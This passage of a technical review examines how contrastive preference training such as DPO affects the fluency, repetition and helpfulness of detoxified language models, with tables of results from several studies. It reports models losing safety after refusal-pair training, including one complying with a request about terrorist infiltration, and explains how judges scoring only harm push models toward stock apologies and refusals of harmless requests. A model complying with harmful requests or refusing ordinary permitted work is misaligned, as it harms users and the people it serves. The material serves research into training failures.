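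| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 38.3% | 21.5% | 2.77 | 3.26 | Own output |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama 3.2 3B | 33.7% | 8.0% | 5.38 | 4.84 | Own output |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37.1% | 13.7% | 2.11 | 4.82 | Own output |

The toxicity figures aren't comparable between studies. Lee and colleagues report an average classifier score. Klein and Nabi report the share of outputs that are toxic, as do Zhang and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues report the chance that at least one of 25 replies is toxic.

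### Ordinary text after training

DPO raised GPT-2 Medium's perplexity on Wikipedia text by 7.6%, which means the model typically gave the correct next token about 7% less probability than before. Lee and colleagues also had it continue 2,000 Wikipedia sentences and measured how much its wording overlapped with the real continuations. The overlap score (F1) was 0.193 before training and 0.195 after. This is weak evidence that the model stayed fluent, because much of the overlap probably comes from common words such as "the".

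The Wikipedia test may also underestimate any loss of fluency, because the training prompts came from the same collection of articles. Any loss may have been greater on other kinds of text.

When Lee and colleagues undid DPO's effect on toxicity by strengthening seven neurons, perplexity stayed at 23.3 instead of returning to its pre-DPO level of 21.7. The loss of fluency therefore came from the other changes DPO had made to the model, which were still there, and not directly from keeping those neurons less active.

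Klein and Nabi found a much smaller increase in perplexity on Wikipedia, only 1%, when they trained Mistral 7B with their contrastive perplexity loss. They also tested the model on text closer to its training data, with different proportions of toxic sentences. On entirely toxic text, perplexity rose from 5.04 to 7.94, as intended. But it also rose by 18% on entirely non-toxic text, from 3.03 to 3.59. The Wikipedia test therefore didn't detect most of the change in how the model handled harmless sentences like those in its training data. A developer looking for this damage should test the model on clean text that resembles the training data, not only on an encyclopedia.

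The effect of training on the variety of the output depended on the starting model. For the base version of Mistral 7B, the score for distinct two-word sequences barely changed, from 0.59 to 0.60. For the instruction-tuned version, it fell from 0.54 to 0.41, and the score for distinct single words halved, from 0.18 to 0.09. The paper describes diversity as largely unaffected, which fits the base model better than the instruction-tuned one.

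Klein and Nabi also trained Mistral 7B with DPO, PPO and SimPO, but for these they measured only toxicity and how similar the output was in meaning to the prompt.

| Training | Toxic outputs | Similarity to the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 0.48 |
| SimPO | 28.3% | 0.46 |
| PPO | 13.9% | 0.35 |
| DPO | 7.4% | 0.32 |
| Contrastive perplexity | 4.3% | 0.40 |

These results can't rank the methods by fluency, because similarity has more to do with relevance than with fluency, and a model can raise it by copying the prompt. Untrained Llama 2 7B reached 0.84 largely because it tended to repeat its prompt, and 77% of its outputs were toxic. Klein and Nabi do associate a similarity of 0.3 or less with text that has drifted from the prompt or degenerated, and DPO's score comes close to that.

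Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also measured DPO's perplexity, but they plot it on a chart without giving a figure in their tables or appendix. Their tables do give figures for REPO, which includes a penalty for changing the original model's predictions on the non-toxic text. REPO raised GPT-2 Small's perplexity on Wikipedia from 28.0 to 28.2 while cutting toxicity from 0.512 to 0.191.

The same table has a more surprising result for a copy of GPT-2 Small trained only on the non-toxic response from each pair. Its perplexity rose to 45.8, and its toxicity fell only to 0.445. In their discussion, the researchers give this perplexity as 34, which is the table's figure for a different method, but by either figure, perplexity rose much more than it did with REPO.

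Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example responses, can therefore make it worse at predicting ordinary text, even when the training data contains no dispreferred responses. If a study compares an untouched model with one that has gone through both fine-tuning and DPO, some of the loss of fluency may come from the fine-tuning.

All these tests used English. *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (2024) reports that DPO on English pairs also reduces the toxicity of several multilingual models in other languages. It links the effect to neurons that promote toxic words in more than one language. A loss of fluency might spread between languages in the same way, and a perplexity score on English Wikipedia would not reveal it.

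### The models' own output

Zheng and colleagues came closer to isolating the contrastive step. Their baseline is BlenderBot, a small dialogue model, after fine-tuning on non-toxic replies, so the comparison already accounts for the effects of imitation. Adding Click's contrastive loss raised output perplexity by 24%. The score for distinct two-word sequences also rose, from 0.40 to 0.49, so repetition wasn't the cause. More varied text is harder to predict, so part of the increase in perplexity may reflect variety rather than bad writing.

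Readers would probably not have noticed the 1.25 points of perplexity that Click added. Human raters compared Click, at a perplexity of 6.5, with five other detoxification methods whose perplexities ran from 6.3 to 9.1. Against DExperts, at 8.9, they judged each method more fluent 18% of the time and otherwise called a tie. The widest gap in their preferences was 24% to 19% in Click's favour, and none of the differences in fluency was statistically significant. If raters couldn't detect a perplexity gap of more than two points, they were unlikely to detect one of 1.25, though nobody asked them to compare Click with the fine-tuned model itself.

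The increases Zhang and colleagues found look more alarming, because output perplexity more than doubled for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. But the starting values are suspiciously low. A perplexity of 1.85 means that the scoring model, which the researchers don't name, typically gave each token a probability of 54%, and good prose is rarely that predictable.

The original models may have been repeating themselves. The test prompts came from ToxiGen, a dataset of machine-written statements about minority groups, and each prompt can contain several similar statements in a row. In one example in the paper, the untrained Llama 3.1 8B responds to such a prompt with three versions of the same insult. If that was typical, the increase from 1.85 to 4.44 could be partly because the model stopped repeating itself. Counts of distinct n-grams or human ratings of the trained models' output could have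 settled this, but the paper includes neither.

Because the average perplexity stayed below 5, Zhang and colleagues conclude that quality remained high. No fixed perplexity threshold can support that conclusion, since a model stuck repeating the same phrase would easily score below it.

Perplexity also rose when the researchers trained the models on two existing detoxification datasets instead of the models' own pairs. Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity rose to 4.57 with one dataset and 4.31 with the other. Qwen 2.5 7B's rose to about 3.5 with each, but more than 30% of its outputs were still toxic. Training Qwen on its own pairs reduced toxic outputs to 13.7% and raised perplexity to 4.82, so for that model a larger reduction in toxicity came with a larger rise in perplexity.

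Llama 3.2 3B is an exception. The self-made pairs gave it both the lowest toxicity and the lowest perplexity. The quality of its rewrites may have helped. A classifier that scores grammatical acceptability gave them 0.985 out of 1, compared with 0.771 for the human-edited sentences in one of the existing datasets. Zhang and colleagues didn't report this score for the other models' rewrites, so it's unclear whether rewrite quality explains why those models behaved differently.

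### Looping farewells

The clearest example of broken text comes from Zhang's solo replication of Constitutional AI on Llama 3-8B. Zhang, who isn't part of the team just discussed, found that the final model sometimes couldn't end an answer. It kept offering further help and wishing the user a great day with a smiley.

Zhang traced the loops that appeared after DPO to the earlier fine-tuning stage. Many of the revised answers in that stage's training data contained repeated emojis, and Zhang concluded that the model had learned from them to repeat whole sentences. The loops therefore don't show that contrastive training damages fluency. DPO may have made the repetition worse, but checking this would require a count of the loops before and after DPO, which Zhang doesn't give.

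Zhang also suspected that the model's small size made it vulnerable, because Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter model didn't have this problem. But the two projects also used different training data and algorithms, so size may not be the reason. Removing the repeated emojis and retraining would be a more direct test. Zhang proposed this cleaning but left it for future work.

### Steering without training

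A developer can also make a model less toxic without training it, by changing its token probabilities as it generates text. Comparing the two methods gives a sense of whether preference training greatly reduces fluency.

Pei and colleagues' method, PREADD, runs the model twice at every step. One run sees the ordinary prompt. The other sees the same prompt after a sentence announcing that the text to follow is threatening, profane or full of stereotypes. Tokens that become more likely after this announcement are probably toxic, so the method makes them less likely:

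$$\log P_{\text{new}} = \log P + \alpha \left(\log P_{\text{toxic}} - \log P\right) + \text{constant}$$

Pei and colleagues set α to −1, which makes each token's new weight P²/P_toxic. An insult with a probability of 0.10 in the ordinary run and 0.20 in the toxic run gets a weight of 0.05. The word "and", at 0.10 in both runs, stays at 0.10. The constant rescales the weights to sum to one. Because most ordinary words are about equally likely in both runs, the sentence around the insult should stay intact.

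The researchers tested this on OPT-6.7B, an open model from Meta, using highly toxic prompts. For each method, people read 400 continuations and judged whether each was toxic, fluent and relevant.

| Measure | Original model | Steered model |
|---|---|---|
| Share rated toxic by people | 0.560 | 0.438 |
| Share rated fluent by people | 0.615 | 0.565 |
| Share rated relevant by people | 0.555 | 0.600 |
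| Average toxicity score from a classifier | 0.375 | 0.299 |
| Output perplexity under GPT-3 | 62.9 | 69.1 |
| Similarity to the prompt | 0.272 | 0.253 |

If the ratings are independent, the standard error of each difference between the human scores is about 0.035. The drop in toxicity is more than three times that, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The changes in fluency and relevance are less than one and a half times the standard error, so either could be due to chance.

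Relevance rose in the human ratings but fell in the automatic similarity score. An abusive continuation may resemble an abusive prompt more closely than a continuation that changes the tone, even if readers find the latter more sensible.

Lee and colleagues made the fairest comparison between steering and preference training. They subtracted toxic directions from GPT-2 Medium's internal state, at a strength that left perplexity on Wikipedia between 23.3 and 23.6, about the same as after DPO. At least in this small model, DPO removed more toxicity for the same loss of fluency, with a toxicity score of 0.208 compared with 0.245 for the best direction.

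### Training strength and model size

Training harder for low toxicity tends to reduce fluency more. When Zheng and colleagues gave their trained model a second round of Click, its toxicity fell from 0.084 to 0.056, and its output perplexity rose from 6.48 to 7.71. Increasing the weight of the contrastive loss, or the margin required in favor of the non-toxic reply, had a similar but slight effect. The choice of pairs also affected fluency. When the preferred reply was always the one to which the model had assigned the lowest probability, perplexity and toxicity were both higher, at 7.37 and 0.200.

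Training on more data doesn't necessarily make the text much less fluent. Zhang and colleagues found that pairs from 3,000 prompts raised Llama 3.1 8B's perplexity from 1.85 to 4.24, while pairs from 20,000 prompts raised it to 4.44. Qwen 2.5 7B's perplexity rose more, from 3.75 to 6.05, when the list of warning words grew from 5 to 100. But the researchers also used a learning rate seven times higher for the longer list, so the extra pairs may not be responsible.

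Steering experiments show how suddenly fluency can decline. Wang and colleagues' method shifts the output of selected attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one token to another. With 18 heads shifted in Mistral 7B, raising the strength from 2 to 5 cut toxicity from 0.289 to 0.046, but it also raised perplexity from 9.5 to 71.8 and lowered GPT-4o-mini's fluency rating from 1.79 to 0.30. Choosing the setting by toxicity alone would therefore have made the text much less fluent. With only five heads shifted, the same increase in strength raised perplexity from 9.5 to 10.5.

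Training can also make a model less toxic only because it stops writing coherent text. Klein and Nabi trained Mistral 7B to make toxic sentences less likely, without giving it any preferred sentences to learn from. None of its outputs was toxic, because it wrote only strings of single characters. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues found a similar problem with RMU, a method that scrambles a model's internal response to toxic text instead of contrasting pairs. Perplexity on toxic continuations rose from 18 to 2,080, and the model answered toxic prompts with gibberish.

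The evidence doesn't show that larger models lose less fluency. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose more for GPT-2 Medium than for the much larger Mistral 7B, but the two were trained with different loss functions. REPO raised perplexity by less than 1% in GPT-2 Small, which is smaller than either. Zhang and colleagues trained four models, and perplexity improved for the smallest and worsened for the other three. No study in this group varied model size while keeping the response pairs, loss function and learning rate fixed, and none measured perplexity after preference training in a model with more than 8 billion parameters.

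## Why can training on pairs damage text that nobody objected to?

Contrastive preference training can make good text less likely because the loss only requires the preferred response to become more likely relative to the dispreferred one. The probability of both can fall, and the loss doesn't constrain the many other acceptable answers to the same prompt. In several experiments with DPO, nearly all of those other answers became less likely. The lost probability can go to a harmful answer or a stock phrase.

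### The same loss from two different models

In the wifi example, the preferred response gained 2 in log-probability and the dispreferred one lost 16, for a DPO loss of 0.153. If the preferred response had instead lost 4 and the dispreferred one 22, the difference would still be 18 and the loss the same, but the preferred response would be about 55 times less likely than before training.

Lowering probabilities is usually the easier way to widen the gap between the preferred and dispreferred responses. A log-probability can't rise above zero, but it can fall without limit. Raising one response's probability from 0.01 to 0.1 and cutting another's from 0.01 to 0.001 both change a log-probability by 2.3, but the rise takes 0.09 of probability from other responses, while the cut shifts only 0.009 to them. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) cites an analysis of DPO's gradients that found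 that DPO tends to prioritize lowering the probability of the dispreferred response.

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) introduced the term "likelihood displacement" for when the preferred responses' average log-probability falls while the loss goes down. The paper calls this benign if the probability moves to equally good responses, such as the same answer in other words, and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

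Some displacement is close to a mathematical necessity. Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred responses before DPO, so those responses resemble what the reference model itself would write. Averaged over the reference model's own responses, the change in log-probability is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] = -\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi) \le 0$$

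so any change to the model lowers the average. Suppose a prompt has two equally good answers, each with a probability of 0.5, and training shifts them to 0.9 and 0.1. The average log-probability falls by 0.51, although the model still gives only good answers.

This argument means that a fall in the preferred response's probability doesn't prove damage. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) recounts a version whose proponents concluded that DPO makes such a fall inevitable. That goes too far, because preferred responses are never exactly typical of the reference model, and their probability has risen in some experiments.

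A fall in a response's probability can even be a correction. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a DPO step raises a response's probability only if the response wins more often than the model's implicit rewards predict. If a response wins 80% of its comparisons and the implicit rewards predict 90%, the next step lowers its probability.

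### One prompt and one-word answers

Catastrophic displacement can happen even with one-word responses and a single training prompt. Razin and colleagues gave models a statement and asked them to say in one word whether they agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers and then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the preferred word's probability before DPO and its lowest probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

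| Model | Preferred | Dispreferred | Before | Lowest | Notable gains by words with another meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 | 0.27 | None |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.77 | None |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 | 0.03 | None |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

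When the preferred and rejected words had opposite meanings, the words that gained the most probability were harmless variants of the preferred word, such as "yes" without the capital. But when the two words meant nearly the same thing, much of the probability went to words that meant the opposite. For example, training a model to say "No" rather than "Never" made it more likely to say "Yes". IPO gave similar results.

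The damage comes from how a model scores possible next tokens. The model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding, and has another list for each token in its vocabulary. To get a token's raw score, or logit, it multiplies the hidden embedding and that token's list entry by entry and adds up the products. The token's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the sum of the exponentials for all tokens.

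If only the hidden embedding can change, a DPO step moves it in the direction of the preferred token's list of numbers minus the dispreferred token's list. In an invented example with two numbers per list, the list for "No" minus the list for "Never" is (−1, 1), and the step size is 1.

| Token | List | Change in logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | (2, 1) | −1 | 0.90 | 0.47 |
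| Never | (3, 0) | −3 | 0.05 | 0.004 |
| Yes | (−2, 0) | +2 | 0.05 | 0.53 |

The first number could stand for how negative a word is. "Never" is more negative than "No", so a step away from "Never" is also a step away from "No" and towards "Yes". The loss still improves, because "No" goes from 18 to 133 times as likely as "Never".

In a real model, training also changes the tokens' lists, and there are thousands of tokens. Razin and colleagues proved that the preferred token tends to lose more probability when its list points in the same direction as the dispreferred token's.

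### A score for risky pairs

In longer responses, the model computes a new hidden embedding at every token, and similarity between these embeddings adds to the problem. Razin and colleagues turned this into a measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = S_w \cdot S_l - S_w \cdot S_w$$

Here S_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings along the preferred response, S_l is the same sum for the dispreferred one, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. If S_w is (3, 1) and S_l is (4, 1), the score is 13 − 10 = 3. If S_l is (1, 3) instead, the score is 6 − 10 = −4. A higher score predicts more displacement. Calculating the score requires running the model over each pair once, without any training.

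To test the score, the researchers used it to rank the pairs in UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, then trained a separate model on each of five groups of 512 pairs, ranging from the lowest scores to the highest. The preferred responses lost more log-probability in groups with higher scores, and gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring group. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, so two responses that share most of their words aren't necessarily similar in the way the score measures.

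The score is biased towards long dispreferred responses, because nearly all hidden embeddings in current models point in broadly similar directions and their sum grows with length. Razin and colleagues therefore divided by the responses' lengths when they used the score to filter data.

### When both responses are refusals

Their main experiment applied this to safety training. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT, which already refused most dangerous requests, and sampled two responses from each model to unsafe prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. An AI judge marked each response as a refusal or not, and the researchers treated refusals as the preferred responses. When both responses were refusals, or neither was, a reward model chose the preferred one. The researchers then trained each model with DPO on its own pairs.

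The training was meant to increase refusals, but it reduced them. On the training prompts, Llama's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar falls on prompts held back for testing. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) describes one case in which Gemma, asked how a terrorist organisation could infiltrate a government agency, refused before DPO and complied after it.

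In over 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. As in the "No" and "Never" example, lowering the probability of one refusal can lower the probability of refusals in general. Some of the other pairs contained two harmful answers, so training on them had to favour a harmful answer. Those pairs can't be the whole cause, because refusal rates also fell when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of refusals.

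The researchers tried three remedies. Adding a fine-tuning term that directly rewards the preferred response's probability to the loss prevented the fall. Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores worked better and raised refusal rates further. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but above that, refusal rates declined again. DPO on a different set of pairs, with responses from many models and human labels, caused no displacement either.

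Filtering also removed 95% of the training data, so the models may have kept refusing because they trained on less. The main comparison can't rule this out, because it includes no model trained on a random 5% of the pairs. The UltraFeedback experiment suggests that the scores themselves matter, since its five groups were all the same size. The filtering also makes sense, because pairs with one refusal and one harmful answer tended to score lowest.

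This failure isn't universal, and Razin and colleagues don't claim it is. Zhang's Llama 3-8B became safer after a procedure that ended in DPO, even though at least one of the pairs contained no harmful answer. The risk is greatest when a developer starts with a fairly safe model and lets an AI judge choose between its refusals, which is now common.

### The squeezing effect

Displacement can also make text unrelated to either response less likely. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, trained small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families on 5,000 pairs and tracked the probability of many kinds of text during training. As DPO continued, the preferred response became less likely, and so did the dispreferred one, paraphrases of both, answers to other questions and scrambled sentences. Paraphrases of the preferred response fell in probability faster than the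 response itself, though they were also good answers.

Probabilities sum to one, so some had to rise. Ren and Sutherland found that the most probable token at each position of the preferred response became more probable, whatever that token was. The total log-probability of these top tokens rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. If the responses were 100 tokens long, the probability of a typical top token would have risen from 0.32 to 0.53.

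They call this the squeezing effect, and it follows from the way models convert logits into probabilities. Suppose tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and training takes one gradient step of size 2 on the logits to make C less likely. The step adds twice each token's probability to its logit and subtracts 2 from C's, so A's logit rises by 1.2, B's by 0.6, and C's falls by 1.8. The last column shows what happens if the same size step is taken to make A less likely instead.

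| Token | Before | After a step against C | After a step against A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

B loses more than a quarter of its probability in the step against C, although nobody objected to B. B's logit went up, but A's went up by more.

The effect grows as the target becomes less likely. If tokens A, B and C start with probabilities of 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01, the same step against C lowers B by 0.12, to 0.21, even though C itself can fall by at most 0.01. A step against A frees a lot of probability, so both B and C gain.

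This is a reason to prefer on-policy data, meaning responses from the model being trained. A dispreferred response that the model wrote consists mostly of tokens to which it assigns high probability, while one from another source may contain many unlikely tokens. But on-policy pairs can't remove the problem entirely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) points out that DPO itself makes the dispreferred response unlikely, so squeezing gets worse late in training.

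The weight in DPO's gradient should limit this damage, since it shrinks once the model ranks a pair correctly. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle both images and text, argues that the weight often doesn't shrink enough. When one response in a pair is obviously bad, the gradient pushing its probability down can remain large and noisy even though the loss is small.

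The three-token example leaves out the push in favour of the preferred response. Where the two responses have the same text up to a given token, the two pushes cancel for every token that isn't in either response, and B keeps its logit. After the responses diverge, the pushes no longer cancel exactly. Ren and Sutherland didn't work out how they interact from there on, so the size of the effect in a real model has to be measured.

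In *Gradient-Gated DPO*, Mouiche and Bahi (2026) trained Pythia-410M, a small open model, with DPO on Anthropic's human preference data. The log-probability of the dispreferred responses fell by 26.35. That of the preferred responses fell by 11.90, which made them about 150,000 times less likely, and that of unrelated responses fell by 27.55. The drop for preferred responses is more worrying than the drop for unrelated ones, part of which may be harmless because an answer to a different question should be unlikely.

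### From squeezing to repetition

Squeezing could plausibly make a model repeat itself. Once a model starts to loop, it can stop only by sampling a token other than the most probable one. The chance of that happening within ten tokens is 40% if the token that continues the loop has a probability of 0.95 each time, but 10% if the probability is 0.99.

Ren and Sutherland suggest this link but don't measure it. They print two examples of broken, repetitive responses and say these were less common with a version of training that reduces squeezing, but they give no count. They also left broken responses out of ChatGPT and Claude's comparisons of the models, so the win rates don't measure whether repetition fell.

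Lai, Lai and colleagues come closer in *TD-DPO* (2026). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Chinese dialogues between therapists and autistic children, then trained it not to go along with a child's mistakes. In each of the 912 pairs, the AI model GPT-4.1 created most of the difference between the two replies by lightly editing one into the other.

The researchers suspected that DPO was disturbing the words that both replies shared. Their method, TD-DPO, gives double weight to the edited tokens in the dispreferred reply and half weight to its shared tokens. The table compares the two methods with SimPO, which averages log-probability over a reply's length. The perplexities are converted from the log losses that Lai and colleagues report.

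| Measure | Fine-tuned only | DPO | SimPO | TD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replies that didn't go along with the child, judged by GPT-4.1 | 58.2% | 86.8% | 77.5% | 92.3% |
| Average length in tokens | 9.5 | 17.8 | 7.9 | 7.8 |
| Repeated four-token sequences | 0.98% | 4.13% | 0.36% | 0.33% |
| Distinct two-token sequences | 97.0% | 90.9% | 97.9% | 97.8% |
| Perplexity on reference replies | 9.5 | 15.0 | 9.8 | 12.3 |

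DPO quadrupled repetition and made the model much worse at predicting good replies. It also made the model less likely to end its text where a reference reply ended, which would explain the extra length. The shared words changed more under DPO than under TD-DPO, while the edited words changed by about the same amount under both.

This is the best evidence so far that DPO itself can damage fluency, because the comparison starts from the fine-tuned model, but it doesn't show that squeezing is the cause. The preferred replies in the training pairs were 27% longer on average than the dispreferred ones, which may have taught the model to keep writing. SimPO's good results fit that explanation, since its averaging removes much of the reward for length. The replies are also very short, so the figures may not apply to ordinary chatbot answers. TD-DPO stopped the repetition but not all of the rise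 in perplexity.

DPO can reduce repetition rather than increase it if the pairs are about repetition. *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production* (2025) describes pairs in which the dispreferred response repeats a passage 2, 4, 8 or 16 times and the preferred one doesn't. Training on them greatly reduced repetition in all three situations where the developers had found it. Pairs meant to reduce harm rarely contain a repetitive response, so they rarely train the model to avoid repetition.

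### Changes to the loss

The most direct remedy is to reward the preferred response's own probability as well as the difference. Adding a fine-tuning term to the DPO loss does this:

$$L = L_{\text{DPO}} - \lambda \log \pi(y_w \mid x)$$

In the wifi example, the model whose good response gained 2 and the model whose good response lost 4 have the same DPO loss. With λ at 0.1, the added term makes the second model's loss 0.6 higher than the first's, so training now favours the first. According to Liu and colleagues, SLiC-HF and RRHF, two methods about as old as DPO, already combined a contrastive loss with a term of this kind. DPO-Positive, from 2024, adds a penalty only when the preferred response becomes less probable than it was under the reference model.

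Such a term protects one response per prompt, the preferred one. Paraphrases of that response may benefit because they resemble it, but the rest of the model's good text gets little help. The term can also do harm if the preferred response is poor, because the model learns to imitate it.

Anchored preference optimization, which comes from the same work as the CLAIR method of pairing answers with their revisions, lets the developer decide which way the preferred response should move. One version suits pairs whose preferred response is better than what the model would write:

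$$L = -\sigma(\hat r_w) + \sigma(\hat r_l)$$

Each implicit reward now has its own term, so training must raise the probability of the preferred response and lower that of the dispreferred one. The two wifi models score −0.38 and −0.30, and the one that kept its good response has the better score. Each term's effect also weakens as the probability of its response moves away from its starting value, which limits how far training lowers the probability of an already unlikely response. A second version of the loss lowers the probability of both responses, for cases where the model already writes better than the preferred response.

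*ACPO* (2026) tests a related asymmetric constraint in models that handle images and text. Under standard DPO, the preferred response's implicit reward rose briefly and then declined, while under ACPO it rose and stayed up. This shows that changing the loss can prevent displacement, but it doesn't show that the resulting text is more fluent.

A stronger KL penalty, which in DPO means a larger beta, reduces displacement without changing its direction. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 means that changes in log-probability a fifth as large give the same loss. The good response in the wifi example could then lose 0.8 in log-probability instead of 4, making it about 2 times less likely instead of 55. But DPO's loss doesn't constrain text outside the pair, so a larger beta protects that text only by making the whole update smaller, which may also leave more of the harmful output. *Displacement-Resistant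 Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) looks for penalties other than the KL divergence that would keep the preferred response's probability from collapsing.

Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, weakens the push against a dispreferred response once the model finds it improbable. In one version, they take the geometric mean s of the response's token probabilities and multiply the dispreferred response's change in log-probability by

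$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big)$$

The gate is 0.99 at a mean of 0.2, which makes training nearly ordinary DPO, but it falls to 0.02 at a mean of 0.02, and the push almost disappears. The gate also keeps the margin in the loss small, so the model learns from the preferred response for longer.

They compared it with other remedies on Pythia-410M. DPO-Shift uses a fixed schedule to weaken the push against every dispreferred response, and Cal-DPO pulls the implicit rewards towards set targets. All figures are changes in log-probability, and the first column is how much the preferred response gained relative to the dispreferred one.

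| Training | Relative gain | Preferred response | Unrelated responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.45 | −11.90 | −27.55 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.81 | −10.60 | −25.07 |
| DPO after fine-tuning on both responses | 8.86 | −12.20 | −20.27 |
| IPO | 8.48 | −0.95 | −7.82 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.77 | +1.03 | −3.02 |
| Gate-DPO | 8.48 | +1.17 | −1.42 |

The three methods that protected the preferred response best also left a smaller gap between the preferred and rejected responses. Mouiche and Bahi argue that the smaller gap reflects healthier training, and judges tended to prefer the gated models' answers. The table doesn't show whether the smaller gap is enough to reduce harmful output sufficiently, so a developer would still need to check that. IPO did well here but may not always, since Razin and colleagues saw displacement with IPO too.

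### Changes to the schedule and the data

Stopping early is the easiest remedy, because displacement builds up over time. In the *ACPO* experiments, the preferred response's implicit reward under DPO began to fall markedly after step 1,000. But stopping at the first sign of decline may be too soon. Ren and Sutherland compared versions of one model after two, four and six passes of DPO, and both ChatGPT and Claude preferred the answers after four. By six passes, the harm from squeezing had probably begun to exceed the benefit of further learning, though the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

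As a remedy, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned the model on the dispreferred responses as well as the preferred ones before DPO. This makes the dispreferred responses more likely, so DPO then pushes down text that is already probable, as in the step against A. After four passes of DPO, ChatGPT rated the resulting model better than the ordinary one 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time.

The remedy worked less well in Mouiche and Bahi's experiments. The preferred response lost slightly more log-probability than under plain DPO, although unrelated responses lost less. They used a smaller model than the one in Ren and Sutherland's win-rate test, and win rates measure something different from log-probabilities, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. Another objection, for safety training, is that fine-tuning on the dispreferred responses teaches the model to write harmful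 answers and relies on DPO to undo it.

Another approach is to drop the preferred responses and train only against the bad ones. Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024) did this in *Negating Negatives* because they were worried that the preferred responses in public safety datasets often contain toxic text. But simply lowering the probability of bad responses can destroy the model, as it did with Klein and Nabi's Mistral 7B.

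Duan and colleagues' safeguard is to contrast each harmful response with a sample of the model's own responses:

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \Delta_i - \alpha\,\Delta_l\right)$$

Here Δ_i is the change in log-probability of one of K sampled responses, Δ_l is the change for the harmful response, and α sets how strongly training pushes against the harmful response. They used 11 samples per prompt, drew new ones as training went on, and added moral instructions to some prompts to make the samples less harmful. If one sample is bad, the other ten dilute its influence.

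This comes closer to protecting text that nobody objected to than a single preferred response does, because the samples represent what the model would ordinarily write. With Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, Duan and colleagues report less harmful output than with DPO and other methods, and similar overall quality. Their baselines also show that training can do damage without a contrast between responses. Fine-tuning the same model on only the preferred responses from a safety dataset lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 38.6 to 33.2.

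## Why do answers become evasive, generic or irrelevant?

When a judge compares responses only on harm, the comparison doesn't penalize a response for saying nothing useful. An apology or off-topic remark is harmless, so it can beat a useful answer to a delicate question, and training then makes such replies more common. Researchers have seen this lead to irrelevant replies, stock apologies and refusals of harmless requests. Preference training also tends to narrow the range of answers a model gives. Unlike likelihood displacement, these problems can occur even when training fully meets its objective.

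### Three answers to one prompt

Suppose a user asks how to get revenge on a noisy neighbour. The model might suggest slashing the neighbour's tyres, explain how to make a noise complaint, or apologise and say it can't help. A judge scoring harmlessness gives the tyre-slashing answer 0 and the apology 1. The advice about complaints gets 0.8, because a complaint could make the quarrel worse.

The best model under a KL penalty multiplies each answer's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales the results to sum to one. With β = 0.1, the three weights are 0.6, 894 and 2,203, so the apology gets 71% of the probability.

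| Answer | Reward | Reference model | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slash the tyres | 0 | 60% | 21% | 0.02% | 0% |
| Make a complaint | 0.8 | 30% | 53% | 29% | 0% |
| Apologise | 1 | 10% | 26% | 71% | 100% |

With a beta of 0.5, the useful answer is the most common, but the model still recommends slashing tyres about a fifth of the time. Tuning beta can't solve this, because the useful answer's share peaks at 56%, at a beta of about 0.32, where the model still gives the harmful answer 9% of the time.

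A slight preference by the judge is enough to cause the problem. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a lead of 0.2 points means that the judge prefers the apology to the useful answer only 55% of the time. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) explains that the ratio of two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards, and grows faster when beta is small. A model that settles on one answer may therefore have optimized its training objective correctly.

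They also point out that two answers with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio, whatever the value of beta. If the judge had given the complaint advice full marks too, it would have stayed three times as likely as the apology. A judge that scores all harmless replies equally therefore doesn't make apologies take over. That happens only if the judge rates every answer with some content as slightly risky.

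### Unrelated replies and one apology for everyone

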